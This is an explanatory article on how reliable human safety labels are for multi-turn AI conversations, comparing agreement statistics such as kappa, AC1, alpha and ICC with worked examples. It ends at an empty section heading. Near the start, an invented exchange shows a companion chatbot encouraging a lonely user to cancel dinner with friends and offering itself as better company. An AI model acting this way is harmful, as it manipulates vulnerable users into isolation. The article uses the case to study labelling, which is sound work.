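# Reliability of Human Safety Labels for Multi-Turn Conversations: Rater Agreement, Test-Retest Stability and Thresholds

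## What does it mean for a safety label to be reliable?

Developers and researchers often assess whether an AI system treats people safely by asking human raters to label its conversations. The raters follow a rubric, a written set of instructions and category definitions. They apply labels such as "manipulative", "user in distress" or "harmful response to a person in crisis" to a span of text, a single turn or a whole conversation. A label is reliable to the extent that repeating the rating process would produce the same label. Much of the theory comes from content analysis, a branch of communication research in which people classify news articles, speeches and other texts by fixed rules. Researchers in that field have long worried that a finding might reflect the reader more than the text.

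### One conversation, two labels

In an invented conversation of eight turns, Ruth, who lives alone, tells a companion chatbot that old friends have invited her to dinner on Saturday and she is dreading it. The chatbot replies that this makes sense, since she came home from the last dinner feeling worse. Ruth agrees that they talked over her all evening, but adds that her weekends are lonely. The chatbot answers that she owes nobody an evening of feeling small, and that she never has to perform with it. Ruth asks whether she should cancel. The chatbot says that it is her decision, but that a quiet night with someone who listens might be kinder to her than a table full of people who don't. Ruth says she has told her friends she is ill. The chatbot says it is glad and asks what she would like to talk about first.

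One careful rater marks the conversation manipulative because the chatbot used Ruth's loneliness to offer itself in place of the people who might have helped, then rewarded her for cancelling. Another careful rater marks it acceptable because the complaint about the friends came from Ruth, the chatbot told her the choice was hers, and a person may skip one unpleasant dinner without having been manipulated. Both raters have read every line, but they disagree about what "manipulative" requires, and they can't settle that with a rubric whose only instruction is "mark manipulative conversations".

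A narrower category might lead the two raters to agree. *INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark for how chatbots behave as companions, has an "Isolation" category for replies that reinforce a user's isolation by "positioning the chatbot as a superior alternative to human interaction". The chatbot's third reply comes close to that wording, so both raters might say yes, but they would be answering a different question from the one about manipulation.

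### From concept to label

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) divides measurement into four levels, adapted from the political scientists Adcock and Collier. The first is the background concept, which is everything that people understand by a word like "manipulation". The second is the systematized concept, which narrows the first to an explicit definition that ties the word to things an observer could find. The third level is the instruments, which include the rubric, the choice of raters and the rules for combining their answers. Applying the instruments to conversations produces the fourth level, the measurements, which here are the labels.

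Wallach and colleagues use text that demeans social groups as their worked example. Their definition breaks the concept into linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. Raters count each pattern in each output, and the sum is the measurement. Even in this simple case, someone has to decide whether sociolinguists, members of the groups concerned or crowdworkers will do the counting. Wallach and colleagues want the definition written before the rubric, because a definition left implicit in the rubric is hard for anyone but the engineers to dispute. In Ruth's case, the choice might be whether manipulation requires deception or whether steering a lonely person is enough.

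*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of companion chatbots, shows how researchers can turn a concept into labels. It defines emotional overreliance as reliance on an AI that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing. The team selected 44 papers from roughly 600 candidates and used them to identify 14 behaviours that a reader could spot in a conversation, such as claiming that only the AI meets one's needs. Five co-authors then labelled 114 transcripts donated by users of Character.AI and Replika, with three to five of them independently labelling every turn of each transcript. They could then accept or dispute the combined labels, and the team kept those that a majority supported.

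That last step produces the aggregated label and discards information. If two of three raters call Ruth's conversation manipulative, the dataset will usually record "manipulative", and a later user of the data cannot tell this case from a unanimous one. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on label quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. Several interviewees believed that some of their items were ambiguous but still gave each a single label because the next stage of the project needed one. A "silver label" is an aggregate, typically the majority vote, that a team treats as the truth. A "gold label" often comes from an expert and serves as the truth for a subset of items.

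Three uses follow, and all of them treat the label as the right answer:

- Evaluators score AI models by how often their conversations receive a bad label.
- Engineers train classifiers, which are programs that learn to predict the label and then screen conversations in numbers that no group of raters could read.
- Researchers check LLM judges, which are language models that apply a rubric in place of a person, by comparing their verdicts with the human ones.

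Nguyen and colleagues made the last kind of comparison. They tested three open language models as detectors, and at least one set-up met their performance threshold for 12 of the 14 behaviours. A detector that meets the threshold has learned to reproduce the majority verdict of a few people, including any mistakes those people shared.

### Stability, reproducibility and accuracy

Klaus Krippendorff, the communication scholar whose agreement coefficient is now common in this work, separates three kinds of reliability by the source of error each one detects. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, he defines them roughly as follows.

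| Kind | What someone compares | In Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | A rater's labels with the same rater's labels at a later time | The first rater rereads the conversation six weeks on. Does she still call it manipulative? |
| Reproducibility | The labels of different raters who work independently from the same rubric | Does a second rater, with the same instructions, also call it manipulative? |
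| Accuracy | The labels with a trusted standard | Was the conversation in fact manipulative? |

Krippendorff ranks reproducibility as stronger evidence than stability but weaker evidence than accuracy. A test of reproducibility can detect two faults, since raters will disagree if they read the rubric differently and also if each of them is inconsistent from day to day. Amidei (2020) similarly notes in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* that a rater who is inconsistent with herself lowers both her agreement with colleagues and her match to any standard. Even a perfectly consistent rater can disagree with her colleagues, though, if she reads the rubric in a way that nobody else does.

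Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, call reproducibility arguably the strongest kind of reliability that researchers can feasibly test. The test is meant to show whether raters are exchangeable, so that another group with the same rubric would have produced much the same data. The raters must therefore work separately from shared written instructions, and they should be the sort of people another team could also recruit. Krippendorff warns that agreement will be deceptively high if researchers recruit close acquaintances or people with a stake in the result, or let raters discuss their doubts.

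By that measure, the companion study gives qualified evidence. Nguyen and colleagues report a median agreement of 0.76 across the behaviours and harms for which they could compute it, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. (The next section explains how such coefficients work and which one fits which task.) They rightly calculated it before the raters compared notes. But the raters were co-authors of the study and had discussed their disagreements after each of two pilot rounds. The figure therefore supports the claim that this team could apply its own taxonomy consistently. It doesn't show whether strangers with only the written codebook would reach 0.76, which matters more to anyone who wants to reuse the labels.

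Accuracy would be the best evidence, but it is almost never available for manipulation and distress. Part of the reason applies to any label. As Krippendorff points out, a team that already had the right answers would not need raters, except to test them on a small sample. That sample is easy to make when anyone can check the label, as with whether a reply contains a crisis line's phone number.

People dispute the concept of manipulation itself. Ruth's two raters could know everything about the chatbot and the friends and still disagree about where persuasion becomes manipulation. Wallach and colleagues make this point about abstract concepts in general, which have no directly observable and universally accepted labels. A panel of experts can supply gold labels, but the experts are raters too. Matching their labels shows that two kinds of reader agree, which is useful to know but is still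 a form of reproducibility.

Distress is different, since there is presumably a fact of the matter, and the person concerned knows it better than a rater does. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap with 729 social media posts from 123 people, who labelled their own posts with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". Six outside raters per post then tried to identify what the writer had expressed. Their majority vote matched the writers' labels poorly, with agreement ranging from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion, where 0 is again chance. Raters who shared the writer's age group, gender and race did slightly better, as did language models on most emotions, though the models' agreement fell in the same low range. One writer had introduced a pet dove with a smiley and tagged the post with love, excitement and optimism, but the words expressed very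 little of this.

These numbers should not be applied directly to chatbot transcripts. The posts were short, some came from Reddit threads that the raters could not see, and choosing among 28 options is harder than deciding whether someone is in distress. A long conversation gives a rater much more information. Li and colleagues also concede that nobody can verify the post writers' own labels, some of which looked spurious, so even this standard contained errors.

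### When every rater is wrong

Validity is how well a label captures the concept it is meant to capture, and raters can agree completely on a label that isn't valid. Suppose a user is enjoying writing a ghost story with a chatbot. Forty turns after setting up the plot, she writes in the first person that she cannot go on, that everyone has left, and that the house is empty. Five raters who see only the last twenty turns all mark severe distress, and all give the same label when they reread the extract a month later. Their labels are perfectly stable and reproducible, but they are not valid, because the user is not distressed.

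Raters can agree on a label that is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues removed 41 of their initial 155 transcripts because they consisted solely of role-play, and a line spoken in character need not reflect what the user feels. If those transcripts had stayed in, the raters might well have agreed about them. Harvey and colleagues list the ways raters can agree on a wrong label: they may misunderstand the concept in the same way, share a false assumption, or misread an unclear instruction in the same way. Adding more raters of the same kind does not help, and may make the wrong label look better supported.

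The definition of a label can also cause less obvious problems. The most common of the 14 behaviours in the companion study is treating the AI as a genuine companion, which appeared in 58 of the 72 transcripts that contained any overreliance behaviour. One example is a user who asks the chatbot for a story about its "life as a spy". Raters can probably learn to spot such requests, but it is much less clear that the requests have anything to do with compulsive or exclusive reliance. A playful user could make one without relying on the chatbot for anything. The study does state that no single behaviour establishes dependence or harm. Still, its main finding, that 63.2% of the conversations contained at least one overreliance-related behaviour, depends on this category, and better agreement among the raters would not make that finding stronger.

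Widespread disagreement between raters still limits how valid their labels can be, because when two raters give opposite answers to a question with one right answer, one of them is wrong. (Some questions may not have one right answer, and later sections discuss how to tell.) Without a standard to compare labels against, a team has to rely on indirect evidence of validity. One test that Harvey and colleagues describe is whether the labels predict what they should. For example, if "isolating" is a valid label for chatbot replies, people who receive many such replies should, other things equal, see their friends less in the following months. Checking this requires data from outside the transcript.

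### The user, the AI and the effect

A safety label can describe the user's state, the AI's conduct or the AI's effect on the user. In Ruth's conversation, these would be her loneliness, the chatbot's flattering comparison of itself with her friends, and any effect the conversation had on her social life. Everyday words don't distinguish them clearly. Calling a reply "harmful" may mean that it was a bad kind of reply or that it harmed somebody.

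A transcript shows the AI's conduct best, because that conduct consists of text. A rater can point to the sentence in which the chatbot recommends its own company over dinner with Ruth's friends. Some judgements about conduct still need facts from outside the transcript. The same sentence reads differently if Ruth's friends really do treat her badly, or if the chatbot has talked her out of five other dinners in earlier sessions. Raters can infer the user's state only from what the user chooses to write, which raises the difficulties that Li and colleagues found.

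The effects of a conversation mostly happen after it ends. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a privacy-preserving analysis tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude, to find out how often an assistant leaves people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that are not truly their own. A chat log seldom shows what a person values or does next, so the study mainly measured the potential for such outcomes. It rated the user's vulnerability separately, as a condition that makes those outcomes more likely. Roughly one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, while severe potential for distorting someone's picture of reality, the most common of the severe risks, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000. Sometimes the conversation did show the effect, as when users sent messages the assistant had drafted and came back to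 say that they regretted it.

Nguyen and colleagues similarly distinguish how people rely on an AI from what happens to them as a result. Their raters marked relational harm only where the dialogue linked a bad outcome to the AI, and excluded problems that users mentioned but that began elsewhere. Reliance behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations and observable harm in 10.5%. The harm figure includes only what users told the chatbot, so it would miss someone who stopped calling her sister and never mentioned it.

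Ruth did report that she cancelled the dinner, but she was dreading it before the chatbot wrote anything, so a rater cannot tell from the transcript whether she would have cancelled anyway. Much of the disagreement between her two raters may arise because one judged what the chatbot did, while the other looked for harm and found one missed dinner. The "Isolation" category in *INTIMA* does not fully separate conduct from effect either. It covers presenting the chatbot as better than human company, which is conduct a rater can find in the transcript, and reinforcing a user's isolation, which is an effect for which the rater has almost no evidence.

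## Which agreement statistic suits which labelling task?

Ruth's conversation is a single item, but a labelling project has hundreds or thousands, so readers need a figure that summarises how well the raters agreed. Several statistics do this, and they can give very different values for the same labels. In the example below, one is 0.96 and another is 0.48. Both are correct, because they measure different things. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a survey of agreement measures for language data, bases the choice of statistic on the type of label, the number of raters, whether any ratings are missing, and whether the team needs to correct for chance agreement.

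### Two raters and a rare flag

Suppose two raters read the same 1,000 conversations and flag the ones they consider manipulative.

| | Rater B flags | Rater B clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A flags** | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| **Rater A clears** | 20 | 940 | 960 |
| **Total** | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement, written $p_o$, is the share of conversations on which the two labels match. Here it is (20 + 940) / 1,000 = 0.96. It is easy to understand, but nearly all of it comes from conversations that neither rater flagged. Two raters who each flagged 4% of the conversations at random would also both leave most of them unflagged.

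Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that the dice would produce. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formula:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_c p_{1c}\,p_{2c}$$

Here $p_{1c}$ and $p_{2c}$ are the shares of conversations that the first and second rater put in category $c$, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Each rater flagged 4%, so $p_e$ = 0.04 × 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9232, and kappa is 0.0368 / 0.0768, or about 0.48. Chance would produce about 923 matches, so the raters could exceed it by at most 77. They exceeded it by 37, a little under half of that maximum.

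PABAK (prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa) uses the kappa formula but fixes chance agreement at $1/K$ for $K$ categories, regardless of how often raters used each label. With two categories it reduces to $2p_o - 1$, which is 0.92 here. Kappa would have had this value if the raters had agreed just as often but each had flagged half the conversations. Because PABAK depends only on raw agreement and the number of categories, it doesn't show how well the raters agreed on the rare flags.

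The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed another replacement for the chance term. His coefficient, AC1, takes this form in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, an article on kappa's behaviour when one label dominates:

$$AC_1 = \frac{p_o - p_e^{*}}{1 - p_e^{*}}, \qquad p_e^{*} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_c \pi_c\,(1-\pi_c)$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the average share of labels in category $c$ across the raters. In the example, $p_e^{*}$ is 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0768, so AC1 is 0.8832 / 0.9232, or about 0.96.

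Agreement on flags is twice the number of shared flags divided by all the flags the two raters raised, so 40 / 80 = 0.50. It leaves out the 940 conversations that neither rater flagged.

| Statistic | Value | What a reader learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.96 | How often the two labels match |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.48 | How far the matches exceed those of two people who flag at these rates but at random |
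| PABAK | 0.92 | Raw agreement, rescaled so that two coin-tossers would score 0 |
| AC1 | 0.96 | How often the labels match, after a small deduction for guessing on hard cases |
| Agreement on flags | 0.50 | How likely it is that a conversation flagged by one rater also has the other's flag |

A developer who wants to investigate every flagged conversation mostly needs the last row. Half of either rater's flags would disappear if the other rater had labelled the conversations instead.

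The values also differ in how precisely 1,000 conversations pin them down. A 95% confidence interval for the kappa runs from about 0.34 to 0.62, because the estimate rests largely on the 60 conversations that at least one rater flagged. The interval for PABAK runs only from about 0.90 to 0.94. (Both calculations assume that the conversations are independent; the next section covers turns from the same conversation, which are not.)

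### Does kappa or AC1 mislead when a label is rare?

Statisticians call the gap between 0.96 and 0.48 the kappa paradox. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* describes the medical version, in which the disease is rare and kappa is low even though doctors agree on nearly every patient. Gwet attributes the paradox to how kappa calculates the agreement expected by chance. According to *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, he argues that this value should never exceed 0.5, but in kappa it can range from 0 to 1 depending on how often the raters use each label.

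The objection has some force, because kappa's formula attributes 923 of the 1,000 matches to chance, even though the raters presumably read most of those conversations and could see that nothing was wrong with them. Gwet assumes instead that raters guess only on hard items. If nearly all the labels fall into one category, he infers that few items were hard and deducts little for chance agreement.

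The comparison study applied kappa and AC1 to diagnoses of personality disorders. For schizoid personality disorder, four pairs of raters agreed on between 88% and 100% of cases. Their kappas were 0.565, 0.600, 0.737 and 1.000, and their AC1 values were 0.757, 0.840, 0.820 and 1.000. The study favours AC1 because it stays in line with percentage agreement. This is a weak argument, because a correction for chance is only needed if percentage agreement is not a sufficient guide.

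The case against AC1 is that a team reporting only this statistic would not notice if a rater stopped flagging conversations. If the second rater never flags anything and the first still flags 40 conversations, the two agree on the other 960. Raw agreement stays at 0.96 and PABAK at 0.92, while AC1 rises slightly, from 0.957 to 0.958. Kappa falls from 0.48 to 0, and agreement on flags falls from 0.50 to 0.

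*SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, compared an automated rater called FanarGuard with human gold labels on 120 responses. FanarGuard matched 101 of the labels (84%) but caught only 7 of the 24 responses that humans had marked unsafe. These counts give an AC1 of 0.79 and a kappa of 0.35. *SalamahBench* rightly points out that a program that called every response safe would have matched 80% of the labels.

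Kappa has its own weakness, because it changes with the mix of conversations even when the raters' skill does not. If two raters each catch 80% of the truly manipulative conversations, wrongly flag 2% of the others, and make their mistakes independently, their kappa is 0.63 on a test set where half the conversations are manipulative, but 0.35 where only 2% are. AC1 rises from 0.65 to 0.95 between the same two test sets, so it isn't a stable measure of the raters' skill either.

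The fall in kappa does reflect a real difference, though. When only 2% of the conversations are manipulative, more than half of each rater's flags are false alarms, so a flag is a much poorer guide to manipulation than in the balanced set. Kappa therefore describes the labels in one sample, and a team that measures it on a test set with many difficult cases cannot assume the same value for ordinary traffic.

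For safety flags, relying on AC1 alone is a more dangerous mistake than misreading a low kappa, because AC1 can be close to 1 when the raters agree on almost none of the flags the project exists to collect. A team that sees a low kappa may rewrite a rubric that already works about as well as a rare label permits. Reporting the four counts in the first table takes one line and guards against both errors.

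*SalamahBench* also shows the coefficients side by side for human raters. Two experts independently labelled 1,440 model responses, and Abdelnasser and colleagues published the agreement for each label before a third person settled the disputes:

| Label | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, two categories | 85.8% | 0.714 | 0.717 | 0.721 |
| Safety, three categories | 78.1% | 0.598 | 0.672 | 0.701 |
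| Refusal | 90.8% | 0.669 | 0.817 | 0.873 |
| Variety of Arabic, six categories | 98.1% | 0.419 | 0.977 | 0.981 |

The coefficients are almost equal for the two-category safety label because the team aimed for an even split between responses that at least one screening program had flagged as unsafe and responses that none had. The experts therefore used both labels often, and chance agreement was about 0.50. The team didn't balance refusals this way, and the published kappa implies that chance agreement on that label was about 0.72. This higher chance agreement is why the experts had a lower kappa on refusals than on safety, even though they agreed more often on refusals.

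In the bottom row, the most extreme case, the final labels put 1,418 of the 1,440 responses in Modern Standard Arabic and only 22 in a regional variety, while the experts had disagreed on 27. Abdelnasser and colleagues correctly attribute the low kappa to this imbalance, but whether the low kappa matters depends on the claim. The labels are ample evidence that the models nearly always reply in Modern Standard Arabic, but not of how many replies were Moroccan or Lebanese. The wide confidence interval for this kappa, from 0.231 to 0.590, is another reason for caution about those counts.

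A practical trap is to compute AC1 and then look its value up on a scale of verbal grades made for kappa. The radiology review warns against this, since the two coefficients are not comparable. Among the personality-disorder raters, one pair's labels earned the grade "moderate" by kappa and "substantial" by AC1. (The section on thresholds asks whether such grades mean much for kappa itself.)

### What 71–77% agreement among clinicians amounts to

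The same arithmetic helps interpret an agreement figure published without a coefficient. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reported that psychiatrists and psychologists had reviewed more than 1,800 model responses to difficult conversations about severe mental health symptoms, suicide and emotional reliance on AI, and judged each response desirable or undesirable. The clinicians agreed between 71% and 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls fair reliability.

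OpenAI reported neither a chance-corrected coefficient nor the share of responses that the clinicians called undesirable. Without that share, readers can't calculate the actual kappa, but they can calculate what it would be for several possible shares, assuming any two clinicians call responses undesirable equally often.

| How the labels split | Chance agreement | Kappa if raw agreement is 71% | Kappa if raw agreement is 77% |
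|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 70/30 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 80/20 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.28 |

So the published range could come from clinicians who agree to a useful extent or from clinicians who barely improve on chance. Under the assumption, the split can't be much more lopsided than 80/20, because two raters who each call 10% of responses undesirable can disagree on at most 20% of them.

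The share of responses that the clinicians called undesirable must also have differed between models, because they found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. If they had called half of GPT-4o's responses undesirable, the share for GPT-5 would be between 24% and 31%. Raw agreement of 74% on both models would then give a kappa of 0.48 for GPT-4o but only 0.29 to 0.39 for GPT-5.

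None of this refutes OpenAI's finding that the newer model did better. Disagreement that affects both models equally would tend to make the difference between them look smaller, so a large improvement can still show up in noisy labels. But the agreement figure doesn't justify confidence in the label on any one response. A small table of counts for each model would have settled the question.

### More than two raters

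Cohen's kappa is for two raters. With more, the usual choice is Fleiss' kappa, which counts the matching pairs of raters on each conversation. If $n$ people rate conversation $i$ and $n_{ic}$ of them choose category $c$, the agreement on that conversation is

$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_c n_{ic}\,(n_{ic}-1)$$

When two of three raters flag Ruth's conversation and one clears it, $P_i$ is 1/3, because only one of the three possible pairs matches. Some studies instead define raw agreement as the share of items on which all raters agree, which makes this conversation count as 0. A percentage for three or more raters means little unless the reader knows which definition the study used.

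The average of $P_i$ over all conversations, $\bar{P}$, takes the place of observed agreement:

$$\kappa_F = \frac{\bar{P} - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \sum_c p_c^2$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of all raters' labels that fall in category $c$. Pooling the labels assumes that the raters share one underlying tendency to flag, whereas Cohen's formula allows each rater a separate tendency. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* presents both chance terms for a yes/no label.

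The difference is usually small, but Cohen's kappa can rise when raters apply different standards. Suppose all 40 disagreements in the first example ran the same way, with rater A flagging 60 conversations and rater B only 20. Cohen's kappa would rise from 0.479 to 0.485, while the pooled version would stay at 0.479. Readers could not detect the problem from either statistic, but they would see it in a list of each rater's flag rate.

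In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) provide an example of raters with different standards. Their benchmark uses a language model to play users who make a harmless request that sounds harmful and then explain themselves. To check that the simulated users were believable, they recruited 38 people and had three of them rate each of 421 user turns for naturalness on a four-point scale. After they merged the four points into "natural" and "unnatural", Cohen's kappa was 0.057 and Krippendorff's alpha (explained below) was 0.069.

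Zheng and colleagues also report that 82.1% of the turns were natural by majority vote, meaning that at least two of three raters accepted them. This is different from raw agreement, which is how often two raters give the same label. If individual raters also chose "natural" about 80% of the time, two of them would match on about 68% of turns by chance, and a kappa of 0.057 would put their actual agreement at about 70%.

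The prevalence of "natural" explains little of this, since matches barely exceeded chance. Differences in raters' standards explain more. One rater labelled 11.9% of turns natural, while another labelled every turn natural, which gives no information about which turns are better. Zheng and colleagues reply that naturalness is subjective and that only 14.2% of the disagreements involved labels from the extreme ends of the scale. This defence would be stronger if they had computed a coefficient on the original four-point scale, where near misses can count as partial disagreements. The ratings give some support to the claim that most people accept most of these turns, but they are no basis for identifying the unnatural ones.

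### Krippendorff's alpha and the distance between labels

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The observed disagreement, $D_o$, is the average distance between labels that different raters gave to the same conversation. The expected disagreement, $D_e$, is the average distance between labels drawn at random from the whole pool. In full:

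$$D_o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_u \frac{1}{m_u - 1}\sum_{i \neq j} \delta(x_{ui}, x_{uj}), \qquad D_e = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{c,k} n_c\,n_k\,\delta(c,k)$$

Conversation $u$ has $m_u$ ratings, $n$ is the total number of ratings, $n_c$ is the number of ratings with label $c$, and $\delta$ is the distance between two labels. For unordered categories, $\delta$ is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they differ. In the example of 1,000 conversations, $D_o$ is 0.04 and $D_e$ is 0.0768, so alpha is 0.48. With two raters, unordered categories and this many conversations, alpha is almost identical to kappa and has the same problem with rare labels.

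Krippendorff's alpha is useful when conversations have different numbers of ratings. It uses each conversation's own number of ratings, $m_u$, so some can have five and others two, and only those with a single rating are dropped. Fleiss' kappa in its standard form needs the same number of raters for every item. However, alpha assumes that ratings are missing by chance. If raters skip the conversations they find hardest to judge, alpha will overstate how well raters agree.

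The other advantage is the freedom to choose $\delta$. On a severity scale of none, mild, moderate and severe, a rater who answers "mild" is closer to "none" than one who answers "severe". The usual ordinal distance measures how many ratings lie between two labels:

$$\delta(c,k) = \left(\sum_{g=c}^{k} n_g - \frac{n_c + n_k}{2}\right)^2$$

The ordinal distance depends on how many ratings fall in each category, so it can give more weight to disputes at the harmless end of the scale than to disputes at the dangerous end. Suppose that of 100 ratings, 60 are "none", 25 "mild", 10 "moderate" and 5 "severe". The distance from "none" to "mild" is 42.5², or about 1,806, while the distance from "moderate" to "severe" is 7.5², or about 56. A dispute between "none" and "mild" therefore counts about 32 times as much as one between "moderate" and "severe". A team that cares most about telling moderate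 from severe should use a distance that reflects this priority, such as the squared difference between scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and should choose it before seeing the results.

Set distances suit rubrics that let a rater mark several techniques in the same conversation. For example, one of Ruth's raters might choose {isolation, flattery} and the other only {isolation}. If each set is treated as a single category, the raters disagree completely. The Jaccard distance is 1 minus the shared fraction, which is the number of labels both raters chose divided by the number that at least one rater chose. In this example, the distance is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. The MASI distance, which language researchers often use, multiplies the shared fraction by a factor before subtracting it from 1. The factor is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but neither contains the other,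 and 0 if they share no labels. The MASI distance between Ruth's raters is therefore 1 − (1/2 × 2/3) ≈ 0.67.

The choice between the two distances depends on how serious it is to miss a technique, so neither is correct in general. An alpha computed with one isn't comparable with an alpha computed with the other. The set-valued alpha also doesn't show which techniques raters disagree about, because it combines them all into one figure. Raters might agree almost perfectly on flattery and hardly at all on guilt-tripping.

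### Why correlation is not agreement

Some rubrics use a numeric scale, such as a harm score from 1 to 5, and researchers often report the correlation between raters' scores. Correlation shows whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. If one rater scores four conversations 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the raters never give the same score. If the team escalates every conversation that scores 4 or more, it will escalate one conversation based on the first rater's scores and two based on the second's.

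The intraclass correlation (ICC) can take account of that gap. It splits the variation in scores into differences between the rated items, differences between the raters' general levels, and whatever is left over. Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, give the two forms that matter most here:

$$ICC(C,1) = \frac{MSR - MSE}{MSR + (k-1)\,MSE}$$

$$ICC(A,1) = \frac{MSR - MSE}{MSR + (k-1)\,MSE + \frac{k}{n}(MSC - MSE)}$$

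There are $n$ items and $k$ raters. $MSR$ measures the variation between items, $MSC$ the variation between raters' averages, and $MSE$ the remaining variation. The letter C stands for consistency, which ignores a constant gap between raters, and A for absolute agreement, which penalises it. For the two raters who are always one point apart, consistency is 1 and absolute agreement is 0.77.

The consistency ICC is also stricter than ordinary correlation. If one rater scores three conversations 1, 2 and 3 and another scores them 1, 3 and 5, the correlation is 1, but the consistency ICC is 0.80 because the second rater's scores are more spread out.

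Badawi and colleagues used both forms of the ICC to test LLM judges. Four language models and human experts with psychiatric training scored replies to 1,000 one-turn mental health conversations on seven attributes, from 1 to 5. On empathy, the judge GPT-4o had a consistency ICC with the experts of 0.835 and an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.288. It ranked the chatbots much as the experts did but gave them much higher scores, averaging 4.78 compared with the experts' 3.96. A developer could perhaps use such a judge to choose the more empathetic of two chatbots, but not to certify that a chatbot scores at least 4.5.

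Even the ranking is less certain than an ICC of 0.835 suggests, because the comparison covered only nine chatbots and the confidence interval runs from 0.331 to 0.891. Badawi and colleagues also averaged each chatbot's scores over all 1,000 conversations before calculating the ICC. Averaging removes most of the noise from individual replies, so the result is weak evidence of how well the judge would match an expert on one conversation.

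Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating the single-score forms and comparing them. If the values are nearly equal, the raters are about equally strict. If consistency is clearly higher than absolute agreement, some raters are systematically harsher or more lenient than others, and a team may be able to fix this with training or by adjusting the scores.

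Another choice concerns whose reliability the ICC describes. The forms above, marked with a 1, apply to the score of a single rater. If $\rho$ is the single-rater value, the reliability of an average over $k$ raters is

$$ICC_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

A single-rater ICC of 0.50 becomes 0.75 when three raters' scores are averaged. With enough raters, the averaged ICC approaches 1 even when individual raters agree poorly. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, 265 players of a rating game scored the accuracy of six items. Their single-rater ICC was 0.31 and their averaged ICC was 0.99. Both are correct, but only the single-rater ICC applies to a project that will have one person read each transcript.

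An ICC can also be low because the items hardly differ, the same problem that rare flags cause with categorical labels. All four LLM judges had their lowest mean squared error against the experts on safety, yet their consistency ICCs for safety ranged from only 0.26 to 0.69. The experts' average safety scores for the nine chatbots all lay between 4.46 and 4.96, so there was little variation for the judges to reproduce. The judges gave roughly the right scores, but most were poor at telling which chatbot was safer. Badawi and colleagues treat the error measure as misleading and rely on the ICC, but the two measures are more informative together.

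Alpha behaves the same way. *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026) reports an average alpha of 0.157 for quality ratings from 0 to 10, but an average of 0.764 for AC2, a version of AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses. For the coherence of written justifications, alpha was −0.043, slightly worse than chance, although 92% of the paired ratings were within one point. The paper concludes that the raters had no serious disagreement, which seems fair, but nobody could use those ratings to rank the justifications by coherence.

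Because the ICC has so many forms, "ICC = 0.8" alone is almost meaningless. Under a widely used guideline by Koo and Li, summarised in *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function*, researchers should report the statistical model, whether the ICC applies to single or averaged ratings, whether it measures consistency or absolute agreement, and its confidence interval. *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients* (Qin, Nelson and colleagues, 2018) found no consensus among specialists on the right formula for people who answer the same questionnaire twice.

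### Matching the statistic to the task

The recommendations below apply to labels on whole turns or conversations. Marked spans of text need other coefficients, which the next section covers. Every coefficient in the table needs a confidence interval.

| Task | Statistic | What to report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Binary flag | Cohen's kappa for two raters; Fleiss' kappa or alpha for more | Raw agreement, the counts behind it, and each rater's flag rate |
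| Severity scale | Alpha with an ordinal or interval distance; absolute-agreement ICC if the scores work as numbers | The spread of scores, the average gap between raters, the distance used, and whether an ICC is for single or averaged raters |
| Several techniques at once | Alpha with a set-valued distance | The distance used, how often raters marked nothing, and separate agreement figures for each technique |
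| Missing ratings | Alpha | The number of ratings per conversation, how many conversations dropped out, and why ratings are missing |
| Rare label | Kappa or alpha together with agreement on flags; AC1 only as an addition | All four counts for each pair of raters, and how the team selected the conversations |

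## What changes when raters label a long conversation?

The coefficients in the previous section compare the labels that different raters give to the same item. For a long conversation, the team first has to choose that item, or unit of annotation, which can be a span of text, a turn, the final turn or the whole conversation. Two raters can agree completely on one unit and hardly at all on another.

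### Span, turn, final turn or whole conversation

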